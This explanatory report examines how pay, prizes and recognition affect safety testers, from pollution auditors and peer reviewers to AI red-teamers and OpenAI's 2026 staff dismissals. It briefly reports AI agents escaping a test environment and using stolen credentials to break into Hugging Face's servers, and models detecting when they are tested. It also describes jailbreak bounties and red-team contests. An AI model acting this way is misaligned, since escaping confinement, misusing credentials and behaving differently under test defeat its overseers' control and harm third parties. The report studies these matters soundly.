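Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had a strong incentive not to find faults. A court had ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors and factory managers told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), far less than the cost of taking the measurements properly, so some auditors were probably not taking them at all.

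Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change these incentives. Their sample contained 473 factories, and they randomly assigned about half to a new system for two years:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
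- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers calculated

(auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings

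for each pollutant, and then averaged the results. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in such an average, so the formula is better at catching biased auditors than careless ones.

Under the old system, 29% of the audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories cut the most.

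Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. However, they have non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right.

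The study measured honesty directly, which is rare, but it did not measure motivation. Many of these auditors were already selling false reports, so a reward probably could not have weakened their desire to be accurate by much. A conscientious evaluator has more of that desire to lose. She might find repeat tests and accuracy bonuses controlling, or she might be glad that somebody would see the difference between her work and Tom's.

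An AI developer pays the people who test its own models, much as factories paid their auditors under the old system. The comparison is imperfect because many factories wanted only an acceptable report, whereas a developer could suffer badly from releasing a dangerous model. Pollution audits are also easier to check, because auditors measure a fixed list of pollutants at known places and a second team can repeat the measurements. A colleague who reran Dana's prompts could confirm her results but would not find faults she had never tested for.

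Employers can also unintentionally reward workers for not reporting problems. Some give prizes to workers whose team goes a month without an injury. Workers can win by being careful or by hiding injuries, and anyone who reports one may lose the whole team its prize. The US Government Accountability Office examined such schemes in *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012). Experts and industry officials told the agency that rewards for low injury rates may discourage reporting, but the agency found little research on whether they do. It distinguished these schemes from those that reward particular behaviours.

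A prize for a launch without safety problems would put AI evaluators in a similar position. They could earn it by testing a safe model thoroughly or by testing a dangerous one too poorly to find its flaws. Evaluators could also stay silent more easily than injured workers, because they wouldn't have to hide flaws they had never looked for.

### Badges for testing software

Programmers often neglect to test their own code. Straubinger and Fraser (2023), in *Improving Testing Behavior by Gamifying IntelliJ*, tried to change this with a plug-in for a popular programming tool. The plug-in awards bronze, silver, gold and platinum badges for actions such as writing tests, running them and checking how much of the code they cover. Running three tests earns a bronze badge, and running 100 earns silver.

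The quality of software tests is easier to measure than the quality of safety tests. Researchers can deliberately introduce small faults into a program and measure the share that the tests detect. This share, called the mutation score, is close to what Dana's manager would most like to know, the chance that a test finds an existing flaw.

Straubinger and Fraser asked 49 people, mostly students, to write and check a short program in an hour. The main comparison was between 17 people who could earn badges and 16 who could not. In Straubinger, Fulcini and colleagues (2025), *Gamifying Testing in IntelliJ*, a larger team repeated the experiment with 174 students, another programming language and two and a half hours of work. The averages were:

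| | 2023, without badges | 2023, with badges | 2025, without badges | 2025, with badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 4.3 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 16.0 |
| Number of test runs | 10.5 | 22.8 | 21.0 | 47.6 |
| Lines of code covered | 48% | 89% | 75% | 81% |
| Mutation score | 44% | 84% | 32% | 34% |

In both experiments, badges led people to write more tests and run them more often. In the 2023 experiment, the tests also became much better at detecting faults. In the 2025 experiment, the students' tests were not clearly better, since the differences in coverage and mutation score were not statistically significant.

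The difference would matter in safety work. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of a serious flaw, and a test's chance of finding it equals the mutation score. If the test found nothing, the remaining risk would be about 19% without badges and 6% with them using the 2023 figures, but about 22% either way using the 2025 figures.

The results probably differ partly because many people in the first experiment would have written no proper tests without badges. Six of the 16 people without badges wrote none, compared with one of the 17 with badges. If those seven people covered no code, leaving them out shrinks the gap in coverage from 41 percentage points to about 18. In the 2025 experiment, only about a fifth of the students without badges wrote no tests. Badges may therefore increase testing most among people who would otherwise hardly test, which makes badges less promising for someone like Dana.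 Straubinger and colleagues also suggest that the 2025 task was too simple for the quality measures to show much difference.

Students in the 2025 experiment also had a reason to favour quantity, because a failing test counted towards a badge as much as a passing one. Those with badges wrote more tests that later failed, an average of 1.6 compared with 0.7. Their tests also had more signs of poor design, though these were mostly trivial, such as leftover lines that printed results to the screen.

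People can exploit badges much more blatantly if they try. In 2023, Straubinger and Fraser told a separate group of eight people to earn as many badges as possible. Two of them used a repeat function to run their tests, one more than 250,000 times and the other more than 1.5 million times.

More encouragingly, badges may have made the 2025 students more aware of gaps in their work. Only 27% of those with badges thought they had written a good set of tests, compared with 38% of those without, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. Straubinger and colleagues think the badges and coverage reports showed students what they had missed. That awareness could help an evaluator report more honestly.

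More than three-quarters of the people who used badges in the 2023 experiment, and more than half of those in the 2025 experiment, said the badges had motivated them to improve their testing. Neither experiment checked whether people kept testing after the badges were gone, so we can't tell whether the badges strengthened or weakened people's own motivation to test. The participants were also testing small programs they had just written, with a clear description of what the code should do, whereas evaluators have no such description of everything a model should never do.

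### Paying and honouring peer reviewers

Scientists who review papers for journals do skilled, critical work, usually without pay. An editor can't easily tell how hard a reviewer looked for errors, especially if the reviewer reports none. Reviewers also share some of an evaluator's sense of purpose. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026), an opinion paper, observes that many review out of professional duty.

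In *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, Cotton, Alam and colleagues tested paying reviewers at the journal *Critical Care Medicine* between September 2023 and March 2024. The journal sent 715 invitations, alternating every two weeks between offering $250 for a review and offering nothing. Invitations that offered payment led to a completed review 49.8% of the time, compared with 42.2% for those that didn't. Paid reviewers also finished about a day sooner.

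A $250 payment did not noticeably affect the quality of reviews. In *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, a conference summary of the trial, Cotton and colleagues report that editors gave reviews in both groups a median score of 75 out of 100. But editors scored only 62% of the reviews and could not know which errors a reviewer had missed, so the trial is weak evidence about how hard reviewers searched.

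Older experiments have produced conflicting results on whether payment harms reviewing. *Paying for Publication with Peer Review* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of journal, summarises two of them. Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor found that cash made referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* faster without crowding out their intrinsic motivation, and that social incentives worked especially well on tenured professors. Flaminio Squazzoni, Giangiacomo Bravo and Károly Takács found that material rewards made reviewing worse and less efficient, but they tested this in an experimental setting rather than at a real journal. The first result is probably a better guide to how professionals behave, since real referees have reputations and habits that an artificial task may not capture.

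The journal *Biology Open* attached a quality condition to its payments. Reviewers received £220 per manuscript only if they finished on time and an editor judged the review good enough. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* gives these results for manuscripts submitted in 2025:

| | Conventional review | Paid review |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations accepted | 23% | 67% |
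| Accepted reviews completed | 87% | 98% |
| Average time to first decision, in working days | 37.7 | 5.5 |
| Manuscripts finally accepted | 61% | 59% |

Editors also gave fewer low scores to the paid reviews. The similar acceptance rates suggest that payment did not make reviewers much more lenient or harsh. But the journal did not assign manuscripts at random, and it changed several things besides pay. It recruited a pool of reviewers in advance, imposed a strict timetable and used the scheme only where it had suitable experts. People who sign up for such a pool may be quicker and more reliable than others even without pay.

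Still, an editor reads each review before the journal pays, so a careless reviewer might not be paid. Managers could also read evaluators' reports before rewarding them, but they would learn much less about how careful an evaluator was from a null result than an editor learns about a reviewer from a page of detailed criticism.

Journals and conferences also honour reviewers. Most software engineering conferences give a Distinguished Reviewer Award to those who contribute most. The 2026 opinion paper describes the award as valuable recognition and a useful line on a CV, but points out that very few reviewers receive one and that conferences need other incentives too. It offers no evidence on whether the award makes reviewers more careful.

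### Paying only for proof

Companies that run bug bounties mostly avoid having to judge effort they can't see. They pay outsiders only for proving that a security flaw exists, so the outsiders bear the risk of searching and finding nothing. Some AI developers also run bounties.

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), Omer Akgul, Taha Eghtesad and colleagues asked bug hunters why they do this work. In a first survey, 56 hunters listed what mattered to them. The researchers then had 159 hunters rate the importance of each item and interviewed 24. Payment and the chance to learn were the most important benefits, while reputation was one of the least important motivators. This counts against the idea that public credit alone would attract many hunters.

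The survey measured hunters' stated motives, not how well they searched or whether payment had changed their interest. It also left out people who had tried bounties and given up, some of whom may have cared less about money. Its findings about learning may apply to evaluators better than its findings about payment, because a salaried employee's income does not depend on finding the next flaw.

A bounty hunter can also move on if one company's software seems secure, because flaws may be easier to find in another's. That suits a hunter who wants to be paid, but it leaves the company knowing little about the parts of its software that nobody found worth attacking. Dana doesn't have this freedom, because Dana's job includes testing those parts.

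Bug bounty hunters' biggest complaints were about communication, such as companies that did not respond to their reports or disputed them. Evaluators may react the same way if managers ignore what they find, and a bonus might not make up for it.

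## How do AI developers reward safety testing, and what happens to unwelcome findings?

AI developers publish more about what they pay outsiders to attack their models than about how they reward their own evaluators. Penalties for staff are easier to find out about than praise, because dismissals and resignations make the news.

### What staff are paid for

Salaries are the most visible reward for safety testing. California, where several of the largest AI developers are based, requires most employers to give a pay range in job adverts. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised a salary of $555,000 a year plus equity for a head of preparedness to lead its work on catastrophic risks.

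But a pay range doesn't show what a bonus or a promotion depends on. Companies usually keep those criteria internal, and the large AI developers appear to do the same. Dana's $2,000 bonus for each severe flaw is invented, and outsiders can't tell whether any developer has a scheme like it. They also can't tell whether a real manager would rate Dana's longer report above the one-line version, or whether anyone has ever been promoted for a careful search that found nothing.

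Developers also commonly pay staff partly in equity, a stake in the company, which gives an evaluator a financial interest in her own results. Suppose Dana's stake is worth *E*. If she reports a flaw, the delay to the release costs the company a share *k* of its value. If she keeps quiet, there is a chance *q* that the flaw causes a public failure, which would cost a share *f*. By reporting it, she changes the expected value of her stake by

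*E*(*qf* − *k*).

Suppose an evaluator's stake in her company is worth $1 million, and reporting a flaw would cause a delay that costs her 0.5% of it, while a public failure would cost her 10%. If the flaw has a 10% chance of causing a failure, she gains $5,000 on average by reporting it. If the chance is 2%, she loses $3,000, and a $2,000 bonus would not make up for it. Her equity therefore rewards her for reporting flaws with more than a 5% chance of causing a public failure and penalises her for reporting less likely ones, including those that nobody would trace back to the model. Few people do this calculation, and a single flaw would rarely change a company's value so much. But people with most of their savings in one company still have a reason to hope that its launches go ahead.

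Equity can also discourage criticism. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement never to disparage the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, and promised to change the documents.

Credit by name is easier to trace than pay. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it listed staff by the part of the project they had worked on and thanked outside testers by name. It added that taking part in the red-teaming did not mean endorsing its plans for releasing the model. This disclaimer matters because a tester who thinks a model is unsafe may not want to be named in the document that accompanies its release.

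An open letter by three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 gives some idea of which achievements carry weight in the field. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni introduce themselves by the papers and strategy documents they helped write, a programme one of them co-led, a term she coined, and an early discovery that models were starting to detect when they were being tested. None of them mentions a long search that found nothing, though that would be odd in a short biography.

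A committed evaluator may value influence over a release more than any of these rewards, because it shows her that the findings matter. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and advises the company's leaders, who decide whether to release. An evaluator can therefore provide evidence for delaying a release but can't order the delay herself.

An evaluator's influence and prospects also depend on whom she reports to. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had broken up the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and handed areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said that the team still existed and that the research leaders for each area all reported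 to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two accounts partly agree, since both describe specialists in charge of separate areas, but neither shows who appraises an individual evaluator. That would be useful to know, because a manager whose job is testing may be more receptive to a null result than one who also has other targets.

### Fees, prizes and bounties for outsiders

Feffer and colleagues examined incentives in their 2026 review of 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. People carried out the attacks in only 38 of these, and the rest were automated. The review lists a monetary incentive for 12 of the 38, a non-monetary one for 2, and none for the other 24, although some organisers may have paid people without reporting it.

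Payments ranged from $38 to $2,000. The review describes five exercises in more detail:

| Organiser | Who took part | What they attacked | What they received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Crowdworkers | Chatbots | Crowdworker pay |
| Meta | Crowdworkers | Chatbots | Crowdworker pay |
| KAIST, a South Korean university | People with experience of stereotypes in Korea | Chatbots | $38 and the chance to contribute to a good cause |
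| Gray Swan, an AI security company | Cybersecurity professionals | Computer systems | $2,000 for ten hours |
| The UK's AI Security Institute | Entrants in an open competition | AI agents | Prize money |

The $38 was for a session of under an hour and the $2,000 works out at $200 an hour, so the hourly rates differ by a factor of about five at most. The people who received $2,000 were competing with an AI agent to break into ordinary computer systems, rather than testing an AI model's safeguards. Their pay is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would pay someone to search for dangerous behaviour in a model.

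Still, the professionals' instructions came close to asking for thorough testing. The professionals were to put severe flaws first, move on and keep exploring if they couldn't find any, and write down minor findings. They were paid for ten hours of work, whatever they found. This resembles Deci's payment for turning up, so it seems fairly unlikely to weaken motivation. It also has the usual drawback that a tester who makes little effort earns as much as one who works hard and finds nothing.

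Competitions avoid that problem by paying for results, but their rules can discourage people from looking for certain flaws. Some of the contests in the review scored people partly on how few turns of conversation they needed, and one gave no points to attacks that went over a limit. Dana's attack on her model worked only when she spread it across a long conversation. In a contest like that, she would have earned nothing for her best finding, and she probably wouldn't have looked for it after reading the rules.

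Some organisers also appeal to people's sense of purpose. In an exercise where outsiders attacked its safeguards, Anthropic told them, "Your contributions could play a key role" in making safety measures keep pace with AI. Participants could also earn money. The economists' reputation model gives some reason to worry about combining the two motives, because payment makes it harder to tell who cares about the work. But when Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang varied how meaningful a job seemed, money raised effort just as much in the more meaningful version as in the less meaningful one.

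Feffer and colleagues conclude that people, unlike AI agents, need either payment or a stated purpose, but this goes further than their evidence. They read the organisers' instructions, which can show what organisers thought would motivate people but not what did. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed had attacked language models out of curiosity and for fun.

Unlike a fee or a contest, a bounty usually stays open until somebody succeeds or the company withdraws it. AI developers run two kinds. One pays for finding flaws in the company's software, such as a bug that exposes customers' data, and the other pays for getting a model to do something it shouldn't. OpenAI's first bug bounty, opened in April 2023, covered software and excluded attempts to make models produce harmful answers.

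OpenAI has since offered money for those too. In 2025 it promised $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get a model to answer all ten of a set of questions about biological and chemical dangers despite its safeguards. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000. The company could also choose to give smaller awards for partial success. Someone who got nine answers with one prompt was therefore not guaranteed payment, even though OpenAI would surely want to know about the result.

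Anthropic ran a public contest in February 2025 to test a new set of safeguards, and participants bore the risk of searching without reward. By the company's count, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them passed all eight levels, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. That averages roughly $15 per hour across all participants, but 335 of them received nothing. People evidently had reasons to take part besides the expected pay, such as fun or the prestige of winning. A company could hardly run its staff evaluations this way, because it needs someone to keep searching after the odds of success have become poor.

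*Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* (Hale, November 2026) reported that OpenAI was raising its bug bounty rewards for "security researchers", one of several security measures it announced, amid growing worries about attacks that use AI. "Security researchers" usually means people who find flaws in software and networks, so the increase does not appear to be evidence that OpenAI now pays more for findings about the safety of its models. If the increase applies only to software, it would widen the gap between what an outsider can earn for reporting a leaked password and for reporting that a model explains how to make a poison.

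Outsiders without an invitation can find it hard to get permission to test a company's models. For their 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues emailed leading companies asking permission to attack the companies' models. They received no replies, and their main experiment instead used models that anyone can download.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have.

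At the start of October, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff. Mikita Balesni, whose job was the closest of the three to Dana's, worked on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Tomek Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. Jasmine Wang co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

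OpenAI said it fired three safety researchers over a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company did not say publicly what any of the three had done.

The researchers gave their own version in the letter, which they addressed to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI and posted on 8 October. They deny having dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required:

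- Korbak, they write, tried to follow the company's policies on outside investigators while the company was still working those policies out. In a post on X that Chan reports, he said OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of the way he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job.
- Balesni was negotiating with other companies over a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable. By the letter's account he consulted his managers, discussed the work with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them.
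- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

They also deny leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

The opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) quotes Balesni as saying he had learned that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The article's three writers had worked at an AI developer or helped whistleblowers, and they side with the researchers.

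If Korbak and Balesni are accurately reporting what they heard, the dispute in their cases is largely about where the limits were. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and sharing them with a well-meaning nonprofit is still a disclosure. But the researchers argue that the rules were unclear and had shifted. "Everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is," they write, if people can now lose their jobs for conduct that was normal a month earlier. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't judge whether the company's policies were as clear as it says.

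Nobody involved has claimed that OpenAI dismissed anyone because a test found something dangerous. Balesni comes closest, and believes that all three lost their jobs "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests" of the company, which OpenAI disputes. The case is therefore weak evidence about what happens to an evaluator who reports a severe flaw to her manager. It is better evidence about the risks of discussing safety problems with people outside the company, which some safety staff do as part of their job.

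Most relevant here, the three write in their letter that the way OpenAI handled and talked about the dismissals has made the colleagues who stayed "afraid to speak", whereas staff could previously disagree openly about safety. The three were in a good position to hear from friends at the company, but they had also just lost their jobs and wanted to defend their reputations, and they give no figures or examples. The letter is better evidence that some colleagues were afraid than that most were.

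### A resignation over the pace of launches

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He wrote that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough", and that the rush from one launch to the next at OpenAI leaves too little time for care. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he had led transparency work on the safety team.

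He would have seen the results of many evaluators' work, and someone in his position has a say in whether readers get Dana's long account of what she did not test or just one line about it. Unlike an evaluator, he could also compare one launch with the next. But he was one person with a strong view, and he did not publish a measure of how carefully anyone tested.

His deeper objection was to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment: releasing a system, watching for problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which cites the news site TechCrunch. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. One argument for iterative deployment is that some faults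 in AI agents may appear only in real use.

Whoever is right, the approach affects what a company has reason to reward. A company that expects to fix problems after a release has less reason to value two more days of searching beforehand, or the person who asks for them. A company that had to get everything right the first time, as Robinson thinks AI developers should try to, would have more reason to praise an evaluator for saying that nine days were not enough.

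TechCrunch reported no link between his resignation and the dismissals, which had become public two days earlier. Staff at OpenAI would still have heard about both in the same week.

### How a dismissal can change the meaning of praise

Praise is easy to give, so employees have reason to compare it with the company's other actions. In Bénabou and Tirole's first model, employees draw conclusions from the bonuses an employer offers, and they can do the same with its dismissals.

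To use invented numbers, suppose an evaluator is 80% sure that her company really wants to hear bad news. Companies that want it also dismiss safety staff occasionally, because some people do break the rules. Suppose the chance of such a dismissal in a given year is 5% at a company that welcomes bad news and 20% at one that doesn't. If she knows nothing else about the case, a dismissal should lower her confidence from 80% to 50%.

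Now suppose the company publicly thanks its evaluators. A company might do this without meaning it, so say the chance is 90% at a company that welcomes bad news and 60% at one that doesn't. The thanks raise her confidence only from 50% to 60%. With these numbers, she would need four independent signs this strong to be as confident as she was before the dismissal.

By the same calculation, a dismissal does no harm if colleagues know what happened and agree that it was a breach any employer would punish. Such a dismissal is as likely at a good company as at a bad one, so their confidence stays at 80%. OpenAI's staff may well know things that the public does not. A company that wants to keep its employees' confidence has a reason to explain a dismissal to them as fully as it can, although privacy and employment law may limit what it can say.

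The same words may feel different afterwards. "Great work, and thanks for keeping it in the team" might sound friendly in September and like a warning in October. If evaluators hear it as a warning, psychology experiments on praise that pressures people suggest that it would no longer increase their interest in the work. Praise could also give them something to protect, as a good appraisal seems to have done for the auditors who stopped following up warning signs.

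Fear would probably affect some parts of the job more than others, because a company can see when an evaluator emails METR but not when one leaves an attack untried. The most direct response to the dismissals would be to share less with outsiders, put less in writing and ask permission more often, while staff search as hard as before. Even that could damage testing, because a careful search is of little use if its findings aren't reported frankly. Evaluators would search less hard only if they came to think their findings were unwelcome or made no difference. Some might search harder, because they now trust the company less to be careful without them.

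All this is inference, because nobody appears to have measured whether testing at OpenAI changed after October 2026. The company's published reports would be weak evidence, since a drop in reported flaws could result from safer models, less searching or less candid reporting.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, suggests using anonymous surveys to check whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. In Measure 8.3, signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture. One suggested sign of such a culture is that surveyed staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and another is that the company does not retaliate against those who do. A third is that the company sets incentives, and gives staff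 who assess risks enough independence, to encourage an "unbiased assessment".

This is the closest thing to an official standard for how developers should reward evaluators, but it is loose. The signs are examples, so a company could sign the Code without changing any bonuses. The Code also doesn't specify which incentives lead to unbiased assessment. A bonus for each flaw found and a bonus for launching on time would bias an evaluator in opposite directions, and a flat salary with equity might bias her too. Signatories don't have to publish their staff surveys, so outsiders can't easily see how they have responded to this part of the Code.

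An anonymous survey at OpenAI, repeated every few months, could test the letter's claim that colleagues had become afraid. It would need separate results for evaluators, because a few dozen people could have little effect on the average for a company of thousands. It would be less useful for detecting lost motivation, which self-reports can miss.

Evaluators in California also have some legal protection. A state law in force since January 2026 bars large AI developers from punishing employees responsible for assessing critical risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law itself. The law protects reports to the authorities and to colleagues with the power to investigate, but not an email to METR. It would probably not protect an evaluator who complained only that she had needed two more days for testing.

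## What have studies of AI red-teamers found about motivation and incentives?

An employer can discourage careful testing without firing anyone. A contract red-teamer in China told Ren and colleagues that on the fifth day of one test, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. He complained about a manager who did not want the results, and he did not mention losing interest in the work himself.

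### Wanting to test and being allowed to

Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said red-teaming began only after developers had built the software. A serious flaw found that late can require expensive changes or delay the launch, so colleagues have reason to resent whoever finds it. At a company that makes an app for trying on clothes and make-up, staff joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

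Another contractor described testing an AI weather system. At first the leaders liked the fake disaster reports his team got it to produce, and considered using them to promote the product. But the team also found that it could pause the system's weather sensors, and that the defenders had no way to fix the weakness. The leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. This is more direct evidence of how managers treat people who report severe flaws than the October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI, although it is one man's account of one project.

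Some employers limit testing by giving testers lists of terms to check. One interviewee worked on a social media platform's comment-writing AI in a team of four. Each member checked a different set of keywords, and the team discussed only those words. An outside expert on a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the model would repeat them. Even a careful tester could miss dangers that aren't on such a list.

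An engineer at an e-commerce company explained why a business might settle for this. She said regulators tend to punish only the worst offenders, so her company aimed to be "the second least" compliant on AI safety. Red teams can also be too small or too junior to push for more. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

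In all these cases an outsider would see perfunctory testing, and might blame the testers' motivation. A simple model shows why that could be wrong. Let *w* be the hours of careful searching an evaluator wants to do, and *a* the hours her employer allows. She actually searches for

min(*w*, *a*),

the smaller of the two. If she wants to spend 40 hours and may spend only 10, she spends 10. An award that raises *w* to 50 makes no difference, and neither does one that crowds it down to 20. Her manager would see 10 hours in every case and could conclude that awards don't affect motivation. The damage would show only if the company later allowed her 40 hours and she used 20 of them.

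In practice, *w* probably depends on *a*. Self-determination theory predicts that people who have little say over their work will gradually care less about it, and a red-teamer whose boss keeps stopping him may well stop wanting to continue. Ren and colleagues interviewed each person once and did not measure motivation, so they can't show whether this happened. The interviewee who called red-teaming "very meaningful" said this was because he was testing systems and people's reactions to them, not stealing anything. But he is not one of the people who described orders to stop, so he may never have had to keep his sense of purpose under those conditions.

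Employers can also restrict testers by demanding originality. The expert with the keyword list said a manager had told the team, "Use your imaginations", and instructed them to avoid documented attacks because engineers would already have fixed those. Ren and colleagues object that this leaves known weaknesses untested. The instruction also raises the question of how rewards for originality affect what testers do.

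### Paying people to try something new

Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025), in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, ran two experiments on this question. They recruited 521 people in April 2025 and 554 in July through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Each person had three conversations with Mistral-7B, a small language model, and had to come up with their own ways to try to make it produce harassing messages.

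Software scored each of the model's replies for harassment, from 0 to 1. It also scored each reply for novelty by converting it into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning and measuring its distance from the most similar earlier reply. If everyone so far had made the model insult politicians, an insult about sports fans would score high for novelty.

Everyone received a fixed fee plus a bonus. The control group's bonus was

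bonus rate × harm,

and the treatment group's was

bonus rate × harm × novelty.

In April, novelty scores ranged from 0 to 1, so the treatment group could never earn more than the control group for an equally harmful reply. That might have made the treatment group try less hard. In July, the researchers changed the range to 1 to 2 so that the treatment group could never earn less.

Suppose the bonus rate is £2 and a participant can choose between two attacks. A familiar one would score 0.8 for harm and 0.1 for novelty. A fresh one would score 0.5 for harm and 0.6 for novelty. In April, the familiar attack would earn someone in the treatment group £2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = £0.16. If the July scale simply adds 1 to the novelty score, the same attack would earn £2 × 0.8 × 1.1 = £1.76. The full comparison is:

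| Bonus scheme | Familiar attack | Fresh attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harm only | £1.60 | £1.00 |
| Harm × novelty, April scale | £0.16 | £0.60 |
| Harm × novelty, July scale | £1.76 | £1.60 |

The new scale therefore changed the reward for novelty as well as raising pay. In April the fresh attack was worth almost four times as much as the familiar one, but in July it was worth slightly less, because novelty could at most double a bonus. Rehse and colleagues intended the two experiments to separate the effect of paying more from the effect of rewarding novelty, but this change means they don't do so cleanly.

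The main outcome was harm multiplied by novelty, taken from each person's best reply in each conversation. Rehse and colleagues had predicted that the treatment group would do better, but in both experiments it did worse. If the schemes made no difference, a gap at least this large in the control group's favour would arise by chance 2.5% of the time in April (*p* = 0.025) and 3.7% in July (*p* = 0.037). These tests covered only gaps in that direction, the opposite of the predicted one. Counting gaps in either direction would roughly double both figures, so the evidence that the schemes worsened performance is modest.

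People in the treatment group were less successful at getting the model to harass anyone, and their best replies were not significantly more novel. They sent about as many messages as the control group, so they do not seem to have given up. The researchers think people found it hard to pursue two goals at once. This differs from the economists' multitask model, in which people neglect the part of the job that earns nothing, because here both parts earned money.

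Among replies above a minimum level of harassment, those from the treatment group were significantly more novel in both experiments, so paying for novelty might work with people who can already find flaws. But this comparison leaves out everyone who tried something new and failed, and the treatment group had more failures.

Paying for novelty saved money in April, when the treatment group produced more novel harm per unit of bonus, partly because they earned less under the formula. In July they earned more under it and produced less novel harm per unit of bonus.

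The experiments show little about crowding out. Nobody measured the participants' interest in the task or whether they continued without pay, and a count of messages doesn't measure how much thought went into them. The treatment group also had different instructions and saw an extra score on the screen, so the extra goal, rather than the money, may have caused the negative effect. No group received a flat fee, so the experiments can't show whether paying for harm was better than paying a salary. The participants were also online workers, who earned an average of £6.41 an hour in April and £9.79 in July, not professional staff who might care about a colleague's praise.

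Rehse and colleagues' paper is also an unfinished draft. It is missing tables and in places gives a different number of participants ("over 200"). No later version appears to have come out by December 2026.

Because the formula multiplies harm by novelty, no evaluator would earn a bonus for an original attack that fails. Dana's two days on the mock hospital network would probably have scored near 1 for novelty but 0 for harm, for a product of 0.

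### Why people say they do the work

Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed attacked language models in their own time. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another described getting "trapped for an hour or two" in an experiment he hadn't meant to start, which resembles the behavior Deci timed when he left students alone with a puzzle.

Many of the same people also valued recognition. Asked about outside rewards, they mentioned credit for adding something useful to the discussion, or attention on social media. One had written a post that about 100,000 people saw. Another said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." So people can enjoy red-teaming and also want credit for it, at least when they chose the activity freely. The interviews can't show whether the attention strengthened, weakened or had no effect on their interest. They also took place within weeks of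 ChatGPT's release, when almost everything a model did was a surprise, so an evaluator testing her fifth model of the year may find less to be curious about.

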